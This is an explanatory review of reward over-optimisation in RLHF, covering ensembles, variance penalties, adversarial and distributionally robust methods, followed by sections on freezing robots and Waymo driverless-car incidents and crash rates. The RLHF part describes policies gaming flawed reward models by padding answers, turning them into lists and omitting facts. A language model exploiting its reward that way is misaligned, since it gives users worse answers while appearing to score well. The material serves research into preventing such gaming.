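Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models in 2023. To measure it without paying people to judge every answer, they trained a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, then used its preferences to train smaller reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

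More comparisons of the same kind may not prevent it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from the starting model's answers, while training moves the policy towards different ones. It shows that standard RLHF may therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data.

### Combining several reward models

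One response is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For an ensemble r₁, …, r_k, the main ways of turning k scores into one are:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ r_i,
- the minimum, min r_i,
- the mean minus a variance penalty, (1/k) Σ r_i − c × Var(r_i),
- a blend, λ × r_nominal + (1 − λ) × min r_i, where r_nominal is the designer's best single estimate.

Suppose five reward models give a plain answer scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and a padded answer scores of 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. With the mean as the nominal reward, the results are:

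| | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance penalty, c = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Only the mean favours the padded answer, because one reward model overrates it. The blend would favour it too if λ were above 0.73.

In the soft-robust objective, the mean corresponds to λ = 1 and the minimum to λ = 0, since the lowest of five equally likely scores is their CVaR at α = 0.8. The variance penalty doesn't correspond to any fixed λ. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, it is equivalent to the soft-robust objective at α = 0.8 when 1 − λ = c × s / 1.4. With c = 0.5, λ is 0.82 when s is 0.5 and 0.29 when s is 2, so the penalty is more cautious where the reward models disagree more. Like entropic risk, it also depends on the units of reward.

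Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can effectively exclude one of the reward models. If one model added 5 to its score for every answer to some prompt, it would fit the comparisons just as well but would almost never give the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

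### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the first three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble contained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In most experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

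With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the average for a single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation even at n = 12,500, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting model that performance suffered. The cautious rules therefore allowed the policy to change more in this comparison. Keeping a policy near its starting model also blocks changes that all the reward models would score as improvements.

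Coste and colleagues also compared the final policies with those trained on single reward models. These are the win rates under the gold model with 25% label noise, where 50% would be a tie:

| Reward model size | Optimiser | Mean | Variance penalty, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
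| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, the mean did almost as well as the penalty, so most of the gain came from simply using several reward models. Under PPO, the penalty's margin was seven or eight percentage points larger than the mean's. The minimum performed much like the penalty, scoring 58.3% for best-of-n at 44 million parameters and 57.9% for PPO at 7 million.

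Disagreement between the reward models helps explain the difference. During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of c = 0.1. Optimising the mean let the policy move towards answers that some reward models overrated.

These results favour caution. The minimum has no weight to tune, and Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of c worked, whereas Javed and colleagues reported widely varying values of λ for their control tasks. A designer could not easily have avoided over-optimisation by picking the best single reward model, because the model with the highest validation loss, normally a sign of a worse model, did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

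However, the label noise was random, whereas people's mistakes are often systematic. A randomly flipped label is as likely to favour a short answer as a long one, so the noise does not push the reward models towards overrating the same kind of answer. But if annotators tend to prefer long answers, every reward model can learn to overrate them.

### Errors that every reward model shares

The main objection to using an ensemble as a guard against the worst case is that its lowest score is only the worst among the reward models that somebody trained. If all five models score a padded answer between 2.9 and 3.1 and a plain answer about 1, all four rules choose the padded one, and their agreement makes the choice look safe.

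Optimisation makes a flaw shared by every reward model in an ensemble much more damaging. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate one bad answer in 100,000, and a search through 12,500 bad answers has about a 12% chance of finding one. If half of each model's errors are common to all five, they all overrate at least 5% of bad answers, and a search through 100 is almost certain to find one.

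Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors using comparisons made by people instead of a gold model. They worked on two summarisation tasks and one dialogue task, with reward models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare a "finetune ensemble", whose members share their pretraining, with a "pretrain ensemble", whose members were pretrained separately.

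All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the answers that optimisation favoured. In one summarisation task and in dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different answer highest out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, and overestimated the quality of the answers that the others ranked highest. Finetune ensembles, the kind Coste and colleagues used, therefore understate the uncertainty.

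When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of n summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. Those picked by the mean score of a finetune ensemble won 87.3% of the time, and those picked by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble won 90%. These figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model that had not seen the comparisons, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation under RLHF.

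Combining the scores more cautiously added little. The rules generally performed similarly, and taking the mean was usually best or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was worse overall, although both the minimum and a penalty based on the standard deviation slightly outperformed the mean for smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Using more varied reward models mattered more than combining their scores cautiously.

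Even pretrain ensembles left several flaws in place, all of which grew during training:

- In dialogue, about half of all answers turned into lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. The reward models in an ensemble tend to give different scores to answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction beyond it. On factual accuracy, every reward model can give high scores to answers that simply leave things out, which may be why ensembles helped least on that task.

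Eisenstein and colleagues agree with Coste and colleagues that ensembles beat single reward models, but not that ensembles eliminate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to practice because real comparisons contain people's systematic preferences.

### A blend of nominal and worst-case reward

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) blended the nominal reward with the minimum, which they considered too cautious on its own. As in BROIL, a higher λ means less caution, but λ = 1 is not quite risk-neutral because the nominal reward comes from one reward model instead of the average.

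The ensemble is a single network with five output heads, each trained on a fifth of the data. Each head gives a mean score and a standard deviation for every answer. The nominal reward is the mean score from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst case is the lowest score from any head.

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. These are plain averages over the 15 that they scored as accuracy, where the starting model averages 62.8%:

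| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 training steps | 63.1% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| After 800 training steps | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% |

After 200 steps, the blend at λ = 0.6 was ahead, and full caution (λ = 0) had produced less than half as much gain. By 800 steps, full caution had caught up, and the differences between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 were about a tenth of a point, far too small to identify a best value. Ignoring the worst case (λ = 1) was clearly the weakest choice, although one school mathematics benchmark accounted for almost a third of its gap from λ = 0.4.

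In a separate test, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean performed between the two, and its performance tended to decline late in training. Yan and colleagues suggest that missing a good answer does little harm in language tasks because there are usually others, whereas rewarding a bad answer can lead the policy steadily in the wrong direction.

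Part of the benefit may come from weaker training. When Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random or constant values, performance fell most with a single random score, less with the lowest of five random scores, and least with a constant reward. The lowest of five standard normal scores varies about two-thirds as much as a single score, so it may change the policy less at each step. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help separate the effect of better rewards from that of slower training.

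The benchmarks also mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether people prefer the answers, so a policy could learn to pad its answers without lowering its score on a multiple-choice test. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent over-optimisation when all the heads make similar errors.

### An adversary inside a confidence region

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the ensemble with a calculation on one reward model. The last layer of a reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers e(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. This makes the reward linear in these learned features, as in the simpler models of inverse reinforcement learning.

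Their method, AdvPO, treats only the weights of that sum as uncertain. An adversary may choose any weights w in a region around the estimated weights ŵ. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of a set of reference answers, the policy's worst-case lead over the reference answers is

ŵ · g − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

The matrix M adds up the features seen in the comparisons, so directions with little data carry a larger penalty. The number b sets the size of the adversary's region.

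Suppose one feature measures relevance, another measures length, and M is diagonal, with entries of 100 for relevance and 4 for length. With b = 2, raising average relevance by 1 incurs a penalty of 0.2, while raising average length by 1 incurs a penalty of 1. The policy can therefore exploit relevance, which is well tested, more freely than length, which is poorly tested.

AdvPO always optimises for the worst case, so λ is 0, and the designer controls caution through b instead. Using reference answers makes the objective a form of baseline regret, with good existing answers in place of a demonstrator.

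The adversary must also choose one set of weights for all the answers, whereas an ensemble minimum can use a different reward model for each. If one answer is longer than its reference by 1 and another is shorter by 1, penalising them separately would give each a penalty of 1. Their average length equals that of the references, so AdvPO applies no penalty. Lavaland's whole-route and step-by-step planners differed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues proved that their objective is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately.

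The first test of AdvPO used 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models, a 13-billion-parameter gold model, 30% label noise and no KL penalty. PPO's gold reward rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high.

They then trained on human comparisons and judged the answers with GPT-4, asking it twice with the order reversed. Three people decided the cases in which GPT-4 declared a tie or contradicted itself. The table shows how often AdvPO's answer was better and worse than its opponent's, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts:

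| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Separate penalty for each answer, same uncertainty estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Separate penalty for each answer, three-model ensemble | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but the adversary accounts for only part of its lead. On summaries, AdvPO led both PPO and AdvPO without reference answers by 57 points, which suggests that the adversary alone added little there. AdvPO led PPO with reference answers by 16 points, which could be chance with only 100 posts. Zhang and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between AdvPO without reference answers and the separate penalty, so the table does not show how much the less pessimistic adversary helped.

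Their method for choosing b is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. They tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 and chose the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest learned reward on held-out prompts. They warn that too large a region makes training overly pessimistic, while too small a region may exclude the true reward.

### Replies to the shared-error objection

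Zhang and colleagues' estimate partly answers the objection because it depends on distance from the data. If every plausible reward model overrated very long answers, the models' scores would agree, but M would still show that long answers were rare in the comparisons. This protection covers only features that the last layer represents. If that layer represents a true claim and a confident false one identically, they receive the same score under any choice of weights.

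Another approach is to make the reward models more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining each model separately helps, but this takes a lot of compute. Yan and colleagues proposed combining reward models from different developers, with 8 billion to 177 billion parameters, but they compared only the models' scores and did not train a policy on them.

Other ensembles save computation by sharing most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output heads on one reward model achieved about the same gold reward as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons (LoRA) resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of output heads. None of these designs removes a preference that is present in all the training data.

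Keeping a KL penalty limits the damage from any flaw in the reward models, whether or not they share it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend the penalty alongside better reward models, but note that it does not correct the models' errors and that a designer wants the policy to change when the improvement is real.

If people notice a flaw that reward models share, they can correct it with new feedback. For example, once half the answers are lists, new comparisons can show whether anybody wants lists. Pessimism about the old data cannot supply that information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

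### Robust preference training in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, the ensemble experiments were several years old and their models were small by current standards. More recent work often uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which optimises for the worst probability distribution within some distance of the estimated one. Not all methods described as distributionally robust guard against a mistaken reward. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists related methods that guard against corrupted labels, changes in users' preferences or poor results for a minority of users.

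*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) made both the reward model and the policy training robust, and also tested a robust version of DPO. Robust training improved the performance of models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on tasks unlike the training data. This is evidence that caution helps when the prompts change, but not that the same caution prevents a policy from exploiting errors in its reward.

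In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) reached a lower peak gold reward during training than plain PPO did. The paper attributes such results to excessive pessimism.

Comparing methods by their peak gold reward unfairly favours PPO, because a designer who cannot measure the gold reward does not know when to stop training. A method with a lower peak could still be the better choice if its gold reward stayed near that peak as training continued while PPO's collapsed.

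The paper instead proposes robust regret, by the same reasoning as Regan and Boutilier. Under that objective, a detailed answer of uncertain quality can score better than a reliably bland one.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) keeps the pessimism but gives it a firmer basis. It replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores, then uses either Bayesian inference or DRO with KL divergence to derive a formula for the effective reward. Penalising an adversary in proportion to the KL divergence of its shift gives entropic risk, a standard result. For normally distributed scores, this equals the mean minus κ/2 times the variance, which gives a justification for the variance penalty.

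For other distributions the two can differ considerably. With κ = 1, the padded answer with scores of 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an entropic value of 0.75, compared with 0.32 under the matching variance penalty. The isolated score of 4 increases the variance penalty, while entropic risk depends mainly on the low scores. If over-optimisation usually begins with one reward model overrating an answer, the variance penalty may detect it better, despite being cruder.

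## Observations of driverless cars in traffic

Too much caution in a driverless car can cause crashes as well as delays. If the car stops without warning, the driver behind has to brake or swerve. If it waits for a perfectly clear gap in dense traffic, it may never move.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

Researchers had already seen this problem in robots that move through crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes unnecessary evasive action.

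One cause is that predictions of where people will be get less certain the further ahead the robot looks. The robot may assume that each person will keep walking at roughly their current velocity, so any error in its estimate of that velocity produces a position error that grows with time. Suppose its estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The band with a 95% chance of containing the person is then about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 6 metres wide after five. If two people are walking 4 metres apart, their bands meet after about 3.4 seconds, and a planner that must avoid both bands can no longer pass between them.

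More precise predictions help in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that they cannot solve the problem in dense ones. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, three friends approaching shoulder to shoulder would leave it no gap. As more people enter a room, their paths eventually fill it. People get through such crowds because they make room for each other, but a robot that predicts each person separately doesn't expect anyone to make room for it.

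Making the robot less averse to risk would not fix this, because the mistake is in its model of other people. Perfect predictions would leave no uncertainty to be cautious about, and a risk-neutral robot would still refuse to walk into a collision it considered certain.

Trautman's alternative predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's own. It multiplies the separate probabilities of the individual paths, then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair of people at every time step:

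1 − k × exp(−d² / 2h²).

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and k, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the repulsion. With k = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two people occupy the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations of paths that bring people too close become very improbable. The combinations that remain probable include some in which the three friends move apart to let the robot through. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination.

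Trautman rejected the simpler fix of having the robot assume that everyone will give way, because it would make the robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". In the joint model, if a person keeps coming, the robot treats this as evidence that they won't give way and goes round them.

*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces the counts from an earlier test of several planners, which covered 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, and the best cooperative planner in 19% of its 108. This comparison overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the planner without it faced denser crowds on average. The cooperative planner's results at each density imply that it would have been unsafe in about 32% of its runs if it had faced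 the same mix of crowds. That is still about half the other planner's rate, although some of the densest groups contain only two or three runs. All the planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

The planner without cooperation was dangerous partly because it was so cautious about getting in people's way. In one run, the robot hit a wall while making room for people. A car merging onto a busy highway is in a similar position, since it often needs another driver to open a gap.

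### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Human drivers negotiate gaps all the time, so a car can learn this from demonstrations. But demonstrations contain few near-crashes, and a car that only imitates has never learned explicitly that a collision is bad. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, addressed this at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Their policy maximises

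E[Σ γᵗ R] + ω × E_demo[log π(a | s)],

where ω is the weight on imitation. The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to what the human driver did. The reward R consists only of penalties. One starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and grows as the gap narrows, and the other does the same for the edge of the road. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, while in unfamiliar ones the penalties dominate.

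Lu and colleagues used recordings of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. They tested the policies in a simulator that replayed the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the human driver's. These results are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes:

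| Method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL, a relative of GAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Penalties only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and penalties | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it had slightly more failures, though the difference is within the noise, and it covered 9 percentage points less distance. The penalties therefore made the car slower everywhere but clearly safer than MGAIL only in rare, difficult scenes.

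Some of that lost distance was avoidable. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, and the car went considerably further without becoming much less safe. A large reward made performance worse. As with λ in BROIL, they had to balance the terms by trial and error.

Training a policy on penalties alone can make it both slow and unsafe. The policy trained this way covered 71% of the human driver's distance and failed more often across all scenes than any other method. In one scene, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind.

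The simulator probably exaggerates this kind of failure. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The other vehicles replay recorded movements, so they cannot brake as a real driver might have. The test therefore rests on the same false assumption that makes a robot freeze in a crowd, which is that other people will not react to it.

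### Stopping in the wrong place

Waymo and Tesla have not disclosed the objectives they use to train their deployed systems, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that Waymo's taxis use theirs. Incidents on public roads can show that too much caution and too much aggression both cause problems, but not which training objective led to either behaviour.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped, so they provide little evidence about caution. The review found that when a Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious.

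In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway before the company had cleared it for freeway driving. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove round it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two of its passengers complained of back pain.

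Stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous, though designers often treat stopping as the safe response to uncertainty.

Stopped cars can also do harm without a collision, and a crash database would not record that harm. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led a number of Waymos to shut down and block traffic, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*. The same article describes a Waymo in Austin that straddled a road in front of an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. The car crept forward and stopped again before clearing the way.

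### More assertive cars and stopped school buses

Waymo has tried to make its cars less cautious, after their caution caused disruption. Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in a lane. Human drivers carefully cross the double yellow line to pass it, although the rules forbid this, and Waymos now do the same. The Journal also described illegal U-turns, aggressive lane changes and cars running red lights.

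The school-bus violations show how a feature meant to keep cars from obstructing others can go wrong. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In Texas and Georgia, Waymos stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to stop "impeding" it.

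Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and announced a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Violations continued, and the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, which also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic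 agent also asks for help when it is unsure, and the safety of doing so depends on getting a correct answer.

In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times.

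NHTSA is also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That comparison takes the approach speed as given. With constant braking, a car travelling at just under 16 mph can stop in the distance it takes to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A slightly slower car might therefore have stopped in time, so fast reactions reduce the need for caution in advance but do not remove it. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time.

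### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025 and suspended the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two recent incidents that the department cited. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states.

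*Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a minor news site, quotes two explanations from the June recall filing. The cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the quotation is accurate, some of these aggressive-looking manoeuvres came from caution about other hazards. A more cautious objective could have prevented them only if it also counted the closed lane as a hazard and estimated the size of that hazard roughly correctly.

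The police block is a clearer case for caution in unfamiliar situations. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he didn't know what such a block meant when he first came across one, but slowed down anyway. A driver who slows down loses little if the caution proves unnecessary, like the vacuuming robot that goes round a strange rug. Waymo issued two further recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand.

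Flooded roads resemble the grey patch in Javed and colleagues' navigation task, which could probably be crossed safely but was occasionally ruinous. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, and it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. According to BGR, a flood swept one empty car into a creek. It is unclear from the reports whether the software misjudged the water's depth or accepted the risk.

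There is less evidence about Tesla. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions tests in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" software sped and passed cyclists illegally. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Neither report gives a crash rate per mile, so they do not support a comparison with Waymo.

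### Crash rates per mile

Incidents attract attention partly because Waymo drives so much. Its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

The best independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's overall crash rates. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the study compared Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent per mile, but in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

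Waymo's own analysis is larger and more recent. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives rates per million kilometres, converted here to miles. The company's Phoenix figures appear in *Data*, a local news report on Waymo crashes.

| Source of the analysis | Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Crashes a human would probably report to police | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
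| Waymo, five metropolitan areas | Any injury | 271 million, to June 2026 | 0.68 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, Phoenix only | Any injury | 69 million, to December 2025 | 0.58 | 1.98 |

Human crash rates vary widely with where and how analysts count. Waymo's benchmark for human crashes with injuries is almost as high as the IIHS rate for all crashes that people would report. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the places and types of road where its cars drive, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, a correction that Clubic puts at 32%. Without that correction, the injury rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 75% below the human rate, so the correction alone cannot explain the gap.

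Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when judging whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in an equally well-equipped car, but it matters less to a pedestrian who will meet either a Waymo or a car from the average fleet.

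These figures also give a rough check on whether the more assertive driving affected injuries. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers both in its data to the end of 2025 and in its data to June 2026. The last three months accounted for 50 million of the 271 million miles. If the injury rate had doubled in those months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen to about 79%. A 10% increase would not have changed the rounded figure, and Waymo may have changed the cars' behaviour gradually, so the check rules out only a large effect on injuries.

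Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where California found an "imminent hazard". It also leaves out incidents in which a Waymo passed a school bus without hitting anyone. Serious injuries are so rare that a car could repeat such a mistake many times before it affected the crash rate. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.
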